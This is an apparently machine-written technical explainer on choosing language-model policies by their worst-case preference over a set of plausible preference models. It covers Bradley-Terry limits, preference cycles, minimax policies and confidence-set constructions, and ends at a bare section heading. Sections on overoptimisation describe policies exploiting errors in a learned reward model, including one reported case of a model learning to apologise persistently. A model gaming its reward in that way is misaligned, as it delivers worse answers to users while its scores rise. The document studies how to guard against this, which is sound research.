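# Pessimism over Preference Models: Choosing the Policy with the Best Worst-Case Preference against a Rival

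## Why is one learned preference model not enough?

Pessimism over preference models is a method for deciding how a language model should answer when the only evidence of what people want is a limited number of comparisons between answers. Chatbot developers routinely collect such comparisons by asking people to read a question and two candidate answers and pick the better one. They fit a statistical model to these choices to predict which of two new answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the fitted model rates highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. But the fitted model can be badly wrong about answers unlike those that people compared. The pessimistic method therefore keeps every model that fits the comparisons about equally well, and scores each way of answering by whichever of these models rates it lowest.

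A *prompt* is the text a user gives the language model, and a *response* is the text the model returns. A *policy* gives a probability for each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. A *preference function* p gives the probability p(y, y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for the same prompt, which the notation omits. The person must prefer one of the two, so p(y, y′) + p(y′, y) = 1, and p(y, y) = 1/2. The *true preference function* p* is the unknown one that generated people's choices.

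The *data policy* is the policy that wrote the responses people compared. It is often the language model before any preference training, though developers also take responses from other, stronger models, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes. The *reference policy* is the model that training starts from, and developers keep the trained policy close to it. The two are often the same model, but the data policy determines which responses the comparisons cover.

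The usual way to learn p is maximum likelihood. From a class of candidate functions the developer picks the one, written p̂, that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

−(1/n) Σ log p(winner, loser)

over the n comparisons. If the class is flexible enough, a pair that people compared a thousand times gets a value close to its observed share of wins. A pair that nobody compared contributes no term to the sum. Whatever p̂ predicts there comes from the choice of candidates and from the way training happens to generalise.

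### Preferences that no score can represent

Most RLHF systems restrict the candidates to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. Each response gets a score r(y), often called its reward, and the score difference fixes the preference:

p(y, y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

Equal scores give 1/2, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Scores are convenient because they give training a single number to maximise. They also force predicted preferences to be transitive, so if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C.

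A population can violate this even when each of its members is perfectly consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a case with three responses and three people:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a person drawn at random holds each of these preferences with probability 2/3. Scores that matched these preferences would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

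A Bradley-Terry model fit to such data still gives each response a score, but the scores depend on which policy generated the responses. Munos and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the data policy. If the data policy produces A, B and C equally often, all three have an average win rate of 1/2 and the model predicts a tie for every pair. If it instead produces B half the time and A and C a quarter each, more of the comparisons are against B. A usually beats B and gets the highest score, while C usually loses to B and gets the lowest. The model then predicts that A beats C with a probability of about 0.58, although the true probability is 1/3. More data from the same policy would not correct this error. A general preference function, which takes both responses as input and assigns a probability to each pair, can represent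 the cycle exactly.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Ye and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry models in real RLHF reach only about 70% accuracy, which they take as possible evidence that human preferences are too complicated for scores. But disagreement among people would lower accuracy on its own. Their direct comparison of the two kinds of model is more informative. Trained from the same base model on the same data, a general preference model beat a Bradley-Terry model on the reasoning part of a standard test by 80.7% to 74.2% at two billion parameters and by 94.8% to 87.8% at eight billion. The two differed by less than two points on chat and safety. Each test pair has a designated better answer, so the result supports the accuracy of general preference models but gives little evidence about how common cycles are.

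### A policy that no rival beats

If preferences can be circular, a best response may not exist, so we compare whole policies instead. Let p(π, ν) be the average of p(y, y′) when policy π supplies y and a *rival* policy ν supplies y′. A policy π is *unbeatable* if p(π, ν) is at least 1/2 for every rival ν.

In the example above, every response loses to some other response. A policy that always answers A, for instance, loses to C two times in three. A policy that picks A, B or C at random with equal chances does better. Against A, it scores 1/2 when it picks A, 1/3 when it picks B and 2/3 when it picks C, for an average of 1/2. It also averages 1/2 against B and against C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

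An unbeatable policy exists for any preference function over finitely many responses, provided policies may randomise. The proof rests on the fact that p(π, π) = 1/2: two independent draws from the same policy are interchangeable. No policy can therefore guarantee itself more than 1/2, because the rival might be a copy of it. By the same token no rival can hold every policy below 1/2. In symbols,

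max over π of min over ν of p(π, ν) ≤ 1/2 ≤ min over ν of max over π of p(π, ν).

By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the two outer quantities are equal when both players may randomise. Both are then 1/2, and a policy that attains the maximum on the left is unbeatable. The argument fails without randomisation. In the three-person example, the left quantity is 1/3 and the right is 2/3 if both players must commit to a single response.

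*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea through voting theory, from Kreweras in 1965 to Fishburn in 1984, under the name "minimax winner". *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) called it the "von Neumann winner" and applied it to systems that learn from repeated contests between two options, such as two rankings of search results. Most earlier work on such systems had assumed that a single option beats all the others. Munos and colleagues then proposed it as a training target for language models, where it is also called the "Nash policy", and Swamy and colleagues showed that a policy can approach it by training against itself. Where the Bradley-Terry model does hold, always giving the highest-scoring response meets this target, because no other policy is preferred to it more than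 half the time.

All of this assumes that p is known. In practice the developer has p̂, and the obvious approach is to compute the *plug-in policy*, the policy that would be best if p̂ were correct.

### What optimisation does to a fitted model

The plug-in policy tends to choose responses for which p̂ is too high. Suppose people compared response A with a standard response 1,000 times and preferred A 600 times. Suppose they also compared each of 100 other responses with the standard one, but only twice each, and that all 100 are exactly as good as the standard. About 25 of them will win both comparisons by luck. If each pair has its own free parameter, maximum likelihood assigns those 25 a preference of 1 over the standard response, against 0.6 for A. The plug-in policy against the standard response therefore picks one of the 25, with a predicted win rate of 100% and a true one of 50%. This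 happens even though people labeled honestly and the fit maximized the likelihood. The error comes from picking the response with the highest estimate, and a larger pool of barely tested responses would make it worse.

A real preference model shares its parameters across pairs, so its errors follow patterns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The language model being trained came to apologise persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed. This is an example of *overoptimisation*, in which a policy scores ever higher on the learned model while getting worse by true preferences. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish this from ordinary overfitting. Overoptimisation arises because the comparisons do not cover all the responses a policy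 could give, so they do not show the effect of switching to the uncovered ones.

The standard defence is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀. Training against a rival ν then maximises

p̂(π, ν) − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π₀ rarely gives. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Systems built on scores use the same penalty, with the expected score in place of p̂(π, ν).

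*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example with three responses to show what happens as the penalty coefficient β falls. The reference policy gives the responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward partly tracks a spurious feature and ranks the rare third response highest. Under the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. When β is large, the probabilities barely change, and average acceptability rises slightly because the learned reward correlates positively with acceptability over responses drawn from the reference policy. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the third response, and average acceptability drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

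The penalty for giving only that third response is log 50, or about 3.9, whether people have compared the response a thousand times or never seen it. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues' main complaint in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) is that KL measures distance from the reference policy and takes no account of how uncertain the preference model is. A low β leaves room for overoptimisation, and a high β also blocks changes that the data support well.

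Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect with a KL penalty in place. They replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, fitted much smaller reward models to its choices on 1,000 instructions, and trained a 410-million-parameter language model against the fitted scores. Beyond a KL of about 200, the gold score collapsed and turned negative. When they collected fresh comparisons on the new policy's responses and refitted the reward models, the gold score stayed positive at the same KL, but some overoptimisation remained after four rounds. The models were small, and the penalty was very light, since at β = 0.0001 a KL of 200 lowers the reward by 0.02 points. The experiment shows that a weak penalty fails, but it doesn't test a well-tuned one.

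Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in 2023 that true reward first rises roughly with the square root of the KL and later falls. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. This work left open how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, and recorded the best true reward that selection against each fitted model could reach. That reward grew slowly, in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over the 500-fold increase in data. For their smallest fitted model, a curve in log M fits almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fits far worse. They explain the slow growth by noting that M comparisons can inform a policy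 about at most 2M responses, and if quality is normally distributed, the best of that many draws lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

An imperfect model need not lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a learned reward equal to the true one plus a constant. This reward is wrong everywhere but harmless because it ranks responses correctly. Errors matter when they favour the responses that optimisation selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) locates these errors among the responses with the highest rewards. In its theoretical model, a reward that misorders these responses can look acceptable at small KL, but the policy's win rate then collapses as KL grows. A reward that ranks the top responses correctly is enough to guide training, even if it ranks the bottom ones backwards.

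The developer cannot see which errors p̂ contains, but can see from the comparisons which of its estimates are well supported. One of the lucky 25 responses won both of its comparisons, so its best fit is 1, but a true preference of 1/2 would make those wins only four times less probable. Response A won 600 of 1,000, so its best fit is 0.6, and a true preference of 1/2 would make that result more than 500 million times less probable. A single fitted model gives only the estimates 1 and 0.6 and discards this difference in support. The alternative is to keep every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as p̂. Ye and colleagues call this collection a version space and Gupta and colleagues call it an uncertainty set; *plausible set* is a plainer term. If "nearly as well" means at least a tenth as probable, pair by pair, then A's preference over the standard response lies between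 0.57 and 0.63, and the lucky response's lies between 0.32 and 1. Pessimism, in the sense Huang and colleagues take from reinforcement learning, means choosing the response with the best worst case in the plausible set. That response is A, whose worst case is 0.57, compared with 0.32 for the lucky response.

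## What does the worst-case rule choose, and what does it promise against a fixed rival?

Write P for the plausible set and μ for a rival that the developer fixes in advance, such as the chatbot already in use. The worst-case rule selects the policy that attains

max over π of min over p in P of p(π, μ).

The inner minimum gives each policy π a score, which is the preference for π over μ under the plausible model least favourable to π. That model can differ between policies. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest score.

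Suppose the rival always gives response A, and the developer considers B and C as alternatives:

| Response | Best-fitting preference over A | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | exactly 0.50 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.95 |

The plug-in policy chooses C, which has the highest best fit. The worst-case rule compares only the lower ends of the ranges, so it chooses B, whose lower end is 0.55, over C, whose lower end is 0.30. If further comparisons narrow C's range to between 0.70 and 0.85, the rule switches to C, even if C's best fit stays the same. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a closer case, where one of two responses has a marginally higher estimated reward but much larger uncertainty. Standard training ignores the uncertainty and favours the response with the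 higher estimate.

Mixing B and C does not help if a single model in P gives both responses their lowest preference values, but often no model does. Suppose P has two members, one with 0.55 for B and 0.95 for C, the other with 0.75 for B and 0.30 for C. The ranges are the same as in the table, but a policy that gives B about 76% of the time and C otherwise scores 0.64 under both models. A developer who took the lowest value for each response separately would still get a valid lower bound, but an overly cautious one.

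Beating one rival may say little about the others. In the three-person cycle described earlier, a developer who fixed B as the rival would always answer A, and would then usually lose to C. A more demanding form of the rule lets an adversary pick the rival as well as the model:

max over π of min over ν of min over p in P of p(π, ν).

Gupta and colleagues study this form with KL penalties on both policies. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the set of all preference functions within a chosen KL distance of a fitted one. The value of this form is only 1/2 even when p is known, and uncertainty about p usually lowers it. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) warns that every policy may similarly look bad, even if some are clearly better than others, in a related game where the adversary picks both the rival and the criterion for judging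 the responses. It addresses this with a KL penalty that keeps the rival close to the reference policy.

### A floor under the true preference

Let w(π) be the worst-case preference for π over the fixed rival μ. If the true preference function p* belongs to P, then

p*(π, μ) ≥ w(π),

because the minimum over a set is no larger than the value at any member. The developer does not have to know which member is p*. In the example, people prefer B to A at least 55% of the time under every plausible model, so they do so under the true one. The plug-in prediction of 80% for C offers no such assurance, since the true figure could be 30%.

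The floor holds for every policy, including one from a training run that stopped early. Unlike a plug-in estimate, it remains valid after a search for the best policy. If the procedure that builds P produces a set containing p* in 95% of datasets, then in those datasets all the floors hold at once, so choosing the policy with the highest floor cannot invalidate that floor.

The certificate fails if P excludes p*. It can also fail if the developer computes the minimum badly, because a search that misses the least favourable model reports a floor that is too high. An underestimate of the minimum is safe. Ahmed and colleagues state the corresponding certificate for the adversarial form: leaving aside the KL penalties, the optimal value V is a lower bound on the chosen policy's win rate for every model in the set and every rival. With penalties of strength β on both policies, the bound becomes

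p(π, ν) ≥ V + β KL(π‖π₀) − β KL(ν‖π₀),

so the assurance weakens against rivals far from the reference policy.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why a score that never overestimates is so useful. Let f(x) be the true value of an option and g(x) the score that a decision-maker maximises instead. They prove that the loss from choosing by g is at most the sum of two terms:

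- the smallest value, over all options x, of [f(best) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]
- the largest value, over all options x, of g(x) − f(x).

The first term is small if at least one good option has a score that is not much too low, but the second is small only if no option has a score that is much too high.

Suppose the true preferences over A are 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C. The plug-in score for C is then too high by 0.40. The bound for the plug-in policy is 0.20, which equals its loss from giving C instead of B. For the worst-case policy, the second term of the bound is zero because the worst-case scores are never too high. The first term is 0.05 because the worst-case score for B is 0.05 below the true preference. The worst-case policy's actual loss is zero.

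Choosing by best fit therefore needs data that are informative about every policy, while choosing by worst case needs this for only one good policy. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have few good policies, many bad ones and too little data to tell them all apart, so the estimate for some bad policy is usually too high. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) similarly proves that, when rewards are linear in known features, the policy that is best under the maximum-likelihood reward can fail, while a pessimistic version comes close to the optimum if the data cover the right comparisons.

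The certificate does not limit missed gains. If people in fact preferred C to A 90% of the time, the worst-case rule would still choose B and forgo 30 percentage points. Minimax regret, a different decision rule, counts such missed gains as losses.

### Why the chosen policy is at least as good as the rival

Suppose the developer may choose μ itself, so that copying the rival is one of the options. Recall that p(μ, μ) = 1/2 for any preference function p, because two draws from the same policy are interchangeable. Every member of P agrees on this value, which means w(μ) = 1/2 no matter how many members P has. The selected policy, call it π̂, has the highest worst case of all, and therefore

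p*(π̂, μ) ≥ w(π̂) ≥ w(μ) = 1/2.

The first inequality requires p* to be in P. The second requires the search to find a policy at least as good as a copy of μ. This is easy to ensure, because the developer can keep μ if training ends with a worst case below 1/2.

The size of P affects only how far above 1/2 the guarantee goes. Removing models from P can raise worst cases but never lower them. In the example, narrowing the range for C lifts the guaranteed preference over A from 0.55 to 0.70. Adding models pushes the optimum down towards 1/2, where it stops. At the extreme, P contains every preference function, as it would if the developer had no data and assumed nothing. The least favourable function then awards each pair of responses in whichever direction hurts π more, and

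w(π) = 1/2 − 1/2 Σ |π(y) μ(y′) − π(y′) μ(y)|,

where the sum runs over unordered pairs of responses. The sum is zero only if π equals μ, so the rule returns the rival unchanged.

A small set is still risky. If P shrinks to the single function p̂, the rule becomes the plug-in rule, and its guarantee of a 0.80 preference for C may be false. A wider set gives up some of the gain but is more likely to contain p*. How wide it has to be depends on the comparisons and on the class of candidate functions.

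The proof doesn't depend on where the compared responses came from, so μ can be any policy the developer can copy. But if the data contain little information about μ's responses, most alternatives do badly in the worst case and the rule stays close to μ. The guarantee also applies only to the average over prompts, so the new policy may lose to the old one on medical questions, for example, if it makes up for this on programming questions.

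### Safe improvement in earlier reinforcement learning

The idea of maximising a worst-case advantage over a known policy is older than language-model training. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire consider a learner that observes an expert but does not know the reward the expert is pursuing. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The learner picks a policy, an adversary picks the weights, and the learner's payoff is its expected reward minus the expert's.

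Syed and Schapire use von Neumann's theorem to prove that the best worst-case payoff, v, is at least zero. By the theorem, v is the same if the adversary commits to its weights first. Once the weights are known, some deterministic policy is optimal and so does at least as well as the expert. They use this argument because the learner cannot always copy the expert: they restrict it to random mixtures of deterministic policies, and the expert may not be such a mixture. Their algorithm finds a policy whose true reward is at least the expert's plus v, minus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations and computation. The number of iterations it needs grows only with the logarithm of k.

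An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng made the learner match the expert's average features, so a learner with a poor expert did almost exactly as poorly. In the game, the learner can do better than the expert. If some policy has a higher average than the expert on every feature, it earns more under any permitted weights, and v is positive. This depends on knowing that more of each feature is good. Syed and Schapire note that a developer who doesn't know this can list every feature twice, once with its sign reversed. But then the adversary can penalise any departure from the expert's averages, so v falls to zero and the learner again only matches the expert. The argument uses no reward data, so all the improvement comes from the assumption about signs.

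In other problems the reward is known, but how the environment responds to actions is uncertain. For these, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, maximise the worst-case improvement over a baseline policy. Their method improves on the baseline where the model of the environment is accurate and follows the baseline elsewhere. They show that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard and use an approximation.

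Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to neural networks that learn from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. Their method, ATAC, trains a policy against a critic, a function that estimates the total future reward of each action. The critic minimises

(estimated advantage of π over the data policy) + β × (inconsistency with the log),

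and the policy maximises the estimated advantage. A small β frees the critic to be very pessimistic.

Their first guarantee assumes unlimited data, a critic class that contains the true value function of every candidate policy, and a policy class that contains the data policy. Under these assumptions, the learned policy is at least as good as the data policy for every β ≥ 0. The proof has the same two steps as the one above. The true value function has zero inconsistency, so the critic's minimum cannot exceed the true advantage, and the data policy's advantage over itself is zero under any critic. With N logged transitions, the guarantee holds up to an optimisation error and a statistical error of order √(d/N) + βd/N, where d measures the complexity of the two classes. A larger β, which means weaker pessimism, therefore makes the guarantee worse. At β = 0 the logged rewards have no effect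 on the critic, and the policy learns to imitate the data policy, as the worst-case rule does when P contains everything.

Cheng and colleagues contrast this *relative* pessimism with *absolute* pessimism, which maximises the worst-case value of π itself. Suppose two critics fit the logged data. The first assigns 2 to the data policy and 3 to a new policy, and the second assigns 9 to the data policy and 4 to the new one. Absolute pessimism compares the worst-case values, 2 and 3, and switches to the new policy, which is 5 points worse than the data policy if the second critic is accurate. Relative pessimism compares the worst-case advantages over the data policy, which are 0 for the data policy and −5 for the new one, and keeps the data policy.

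The difference also appeared in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots. On a log that mixed medium and expert behaviour for a one-legged hopping robot, the data policy scored 65, ATAC scored 112 and its absolute version scored 47, although they had tuned β separately for each version. On some other logs the two versions performed about equally. On logs of human demonstrations, ATAC scored far below the demonstrators, with 53 against 208 on one hand-manipulation task and 0.1 against 86 on another. No other method they compared improved on the demonstrators either. They suspect that their policy class could not represent the demonstrators' behaviour. If so, ATAC could not have copied the demonstrators, and the proof assumes that it can. A chatbot developer would face the same problem if μ stood for human writers or a much stronger model.

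### Subtracting a baseline from a learned reward

A preference function compares two policies by definition, so pessimism about p(π, μ) is always relative. Developers who learn a reward have to build the comparison in. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on score differences, so the data cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore maximise the worst case of

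(expected reward of π) − (expected reward of a reference distribution)

over all reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. They call the resemblance to Cheng and colleagues' method superficial, since the purpose there was robustness to the choice of β. The subtraction nonetheless produces the same kind of guarantee: with high probability, the chosen policy's true expected reward is at least that of the reference.

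Zhan and colleagues assume that the chance of preferring one response rises with the reward difference in a known way, that rewards are bounded, and that the true reward is among the candidates. They do not require good coverage for the comparison with the reference, but coverage matters for any other target policy, and their error bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. They recommend using the distribution of one side of the comparisons as the reference, so that the result is at least as good as the data. If the developer has to estimate that distribution's average reward from samples, this adds another error of order 1/√N.

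With linear rewards it is possible to write the worst case down explicitly. Let the reward be θ·h(y) for a feature vector h(y), and let the plausible θ form an ellipsoid of radius ρ around the estimate θ̂, with a matrix Σ that records how much data there is in each direction. If d is the average feature vector of π minus that of μ, the worst-case advantage of π is

θ̂·d − ρ √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d).

The second term penalizes uncertainty. It is zero when π has the same average features as μ, and it grows fastest in directions with little data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of this kind for language models, based on the distance from the average features of the model's responses before preference training.

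Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the set with a price. Write D(π, r) for the expected reward of π minus that of a baseline policy, and ℓ(r) for the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under r. Apart from a KL penalty, they maximise over π the minimum over all candidate rewards r of

η D(π, r) + ℓ(r).

No reward function is off limits, but one that fits the data badly pays for it through ℓ. Copying the baseline makes D zero for every r and earns ℓ(r̂), where r̂ is the best fit. The chosen policy π̂ must score at least as much, even when r is the true reward r*, which gives

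D(π̂, r*) ≥ −[ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r̂)] / η.

The guarantee is no longer exact, because the true reward almost always fits a finite sample slightly worse than the best-fitting reward does. The policy π̂ may fall short of the baseline by that difference in fit divided by η.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the true reward is among the candidates. With η set in proportion to 1/√N, the error bound also shrinks as 1/√N. Its constants are so large that, for rewards between 0 and 5 and with the baseline itself as the target, the bound drops below the full range of the reward only after more than seven million comparisons. The theorem therefore establishes the rate of improvement but guarantees little at the size of typical preference datasets. The baseline in the experiments is the distribution of the preferred responses in the data, which is a more ambitious choice of rival than the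 data policy as a whole.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also avoid an explicit set. They train the policy against a reward model that lowers the policy's advantage over the data policy and is penalized for departing from the best fit. The penalty is the average absolute change in reward differences between pairs drawn from the data policy. It leads to a guarantee on how many comparisons the method needs, provided the data cover the optimal policy. They chose it over the more obvious penalty, the loss in likelihood with no adjustable weight, because that penalty does not lead to such a guarantee.

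These reward-based results all concern average reward, which can rank policies differently from the preference probability. Suppose the baseline always earns a reward of 0, and a new policy earns −2 in 70% of cases and 6 in the other 30%. The new policy's average reward is 0.4, so it improves on the baseline by that measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, people prefer it to the baseline only about 38% of the time. If the true preference function were in the plausible set, the worst-case rule on p(π, μ) would reject this policy, because its worst case would be at most about 0.38 and a copy of the baseline scores 0.5.

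## How do comparisons define the set of plausible models, and which comparisons shrink it?

To apply the worst-case rule, the developer must turn a list of labelled comparisons into a plausible set P that contains the true preference function p\* and is no larger than necessary. Let F be the class of candidate functions, for instance all possible settings of one neural network. Assume for now that F is finite, with |F| members, and that p\* is one of them. Theorists call the second assumption *realizability*.

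### Three ways to draw the boundary

Gupta and colleagues draw the boundary by likelihood. With L(p) for the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under p, they keep every p in F that satisfies

L(p) ≤ L(p̂) + c.

Over n comparisons, a member of this set may make the recorded choices less probable than p̂ does by a factor of up to exp(nc). They ask only that c be large enough for the set to contain p\*, but a short argument gives a sufficient value. Take one candidate p, and divide the probability it gives to a label by the probability p\* gives to the same label. If the labels come from p\*, this ratio averages

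p\* · (p/p\*) + (1 − p\*) · (1 − p)/(1 − p\*) = 1.

The ratio for all n labels is the product of the single ratios, so it also averages 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds |F|/δ with probability at most δ/|F|, so the chance that it does so for any of the |F| candidates is at most δ. Since p̂ is one of the candidates, setting c = ln(|F|/δ)/n puts p\* in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. This boundary is generous, because with a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the set keeps functions that make the data up to 20 million times less probable than p̂ does.

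Ye and colleagues measure distance from the best fit instead. They keep every p with

Σ (p(yᵢ, yᵢ′) − p̂(yᵢ, yᵢ′))² ≤ R,

where the sum runs over the n recorded pairs. To see that p\* lies in this set, take the square root of the same likelihood ratio. On a comparison where p and p\* differ by Δ, the square root averages at most 1 − Δ²/2, which is no more than exp(−Δ²/2). Over all n comparisons it averages at most exp(−S/2), where S is the sum of the Δ². Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every candidate at once,

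√(likelihood ratio) ≤ (|F|/δ) exp(−S/2).

The left side is at least 1 for p̂, because p̂ fits the data at least as well as p\* does. Taking logarithms shows that the squared distance between p̂ and p\* is at most 2 ln(|F|/δ), so this value of R suffices. Ye and colleagues give R = ln(|F|/δ), half as large. Their proof uses the same argument but omits the factor 1/2 in the exponent. Restoring it changes their later bounds only by a constant factor.

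The third construction, from Ahmed and colleagues, is a ball around a nominal estimate p°. For two probabilities a and b, let KL(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The ball contains every preference function with

Σ KL(p(y, y′)‖p°(y, y′)) ≤ ρ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of available responses to a prompt, including pairs that nobody compared. All pairs share the one budget ρ. If p° is 0.6 on some pair and ρ is 0.1, an adversary can lower that preference to 0.38 by spending the whole budget there. If it divides the budget equally between two such pairs, it can lower each only to 0.44. Ahmed and colleagues leave ρ to the judgment of experts or users, or to a statistical bound where p° comes from data.

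The three sets treat untested pairs differently. Suppose each pair k has its own free parameter, and the data contain n_k comparisons of it. The conditions become:

- likelihood: Σ n_k KL(p̂_k‖p_k) ≤ nc
- squared distance: Σ n_k (p_k − p̂_k)² ≤ R
- KL ball: Σ KL(p_k‖p°_k) ≤ ρ.

Under the first two conditions, a departure from the best fit counts more against a model on pairs that people compared often, and not at all on pairs that nobody compared. In the KL ball, it counts the same on every pair. Suppose p° is 0.9 on an untested pair whose true value is 0.3. The ball contains p\* only if ρ is at least 1.03. With ρ that large, the adversary could also lower a preference of 0.6 to zero on a pair that people had compared thousands of times. The ball is better suited to another kind of uncertainty that Ahmed and colleagues have in mind, such as a later change in who gives the feedback. More labels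 from today's users would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Four meanings of "size"

A large class of candidates can leave a narrow plausible set, and a set with a small radius can still be very wide where it matters. As an example, let F have a million members, let people compare A with B 10,000 times, and let the rival always answer C. With δ = 0.05:

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
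| Class size | Number of candidates before any data | 1,000,000 |
| Radius | How much worse than p̂ a member may fit | R = 33.6 |
| Width on the data | Largest disagreement between members about comparisons like the recorded ones | at most 0.12 |
| Width against the rival | Largest disagreement about comparisons between the chosen policy and the rival | up to 1 |

The radius R depends on the number of candidate models only through its logarithm, so a billion candidates instead of a million would raise R from 33.6 to 47.4. R doesn't fall as data arrive, but it limits the sum of squared distances from p̂ over all n comparisons, so the average squared distance is at most R/n, which shrinks as n grows. In the example, each model in the set is within √(33.6/10,000) = 0.058 of p̂ on A against B, so two models can differ by at most twice that.

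Gupta and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the width on the data, which they define as the average absolute disagreement between two members of the set when the data policy supplies both responses. But the worst-case rule depends on the width against the rival, which might stay at 1 even after ten million more comparisons of A with B. *Coverage* connects the two widths. When coverage is good, disagreement about comparisons with the rival is at most a modest multiple of disagreement on the data.

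### What one comparison implies about another

For a single pair, Hoeffding's inequality gives the plausible range directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true preference lies within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the observed share of wins. At δ = 0.05 this half-width is 0.136 for 100 comparisons, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000, so a range ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many labels. A pair that nobody compared keeps the full range from 0 to 1. A single label is no better, because the formula then gives a half-width above 1. If the ranges for 100 pairs must all hold at once, each needs δ/100 in place of δ, and the half-width at 100 comparisons per pair rises from 0.136 to 0.204.

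Language-model data often contain only one label per pair. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, for example, the language model writes two new responses to each prompt and the judge compares them once. Such data would be useless for fitting a preference model with a free parameter for every pair. The developer can learn about one pair from labels on another only through the structure of F.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferences between A and B and between B and C determine the preference between A and C. Suppose p(A, B) = 0.8 and p(B, C) = 0.7, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. Because score differences add, the odds multiply, so A must beat C at odds of 28 to 3, or with probability of about 0.90, even if nobody compared A with C. With a general preference function, p(A, C) could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

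The inference also works with ranges. If p(A, B) lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and p(B, C) between 0.65 and 0.75, then p(A, C) lies between 0.85 and 0.94. But uncertainty accumulates along a chain of comparisons. With ten links that each range from 0.45 to 0.55, the preference between the two ends can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. A few direct comparisons of the end points would narrow that range more than many further labels along the chain.

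This precision is misleading if the assumption behind it is false. In the three-person cycle described earlier, a Bradley-Terry model fit only to A against B and B against C implies p(A, C) = 0.8, although the true value is 1/3. More labels on those two pairs would exclude the true value more firmly.

If the score depends on features, past comparisons can help predict the preference between two new responses even when neither response appeared in them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the score is a weighted sum of d known features. Each comparison then gives the developer information about the weighted difference between two responses' features. If past comparisons varied length and politeness independently, they determine the preference between two new responses that differ only in those features. Ye and colleagues show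 that, under this assumption, the uncertainty about one policy against another, relative to the error on past data, is at most 1 + e^B times the square root in the earlier formula for linear rewards, where B bounds the size of the scores. The factor 1 + e^B is needed because labels on one-sided comparisons reveal little about the size of the score gap. For example, score leads of 5 and 7 both give a preference above 0.99.

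### Classes with infinitely many members

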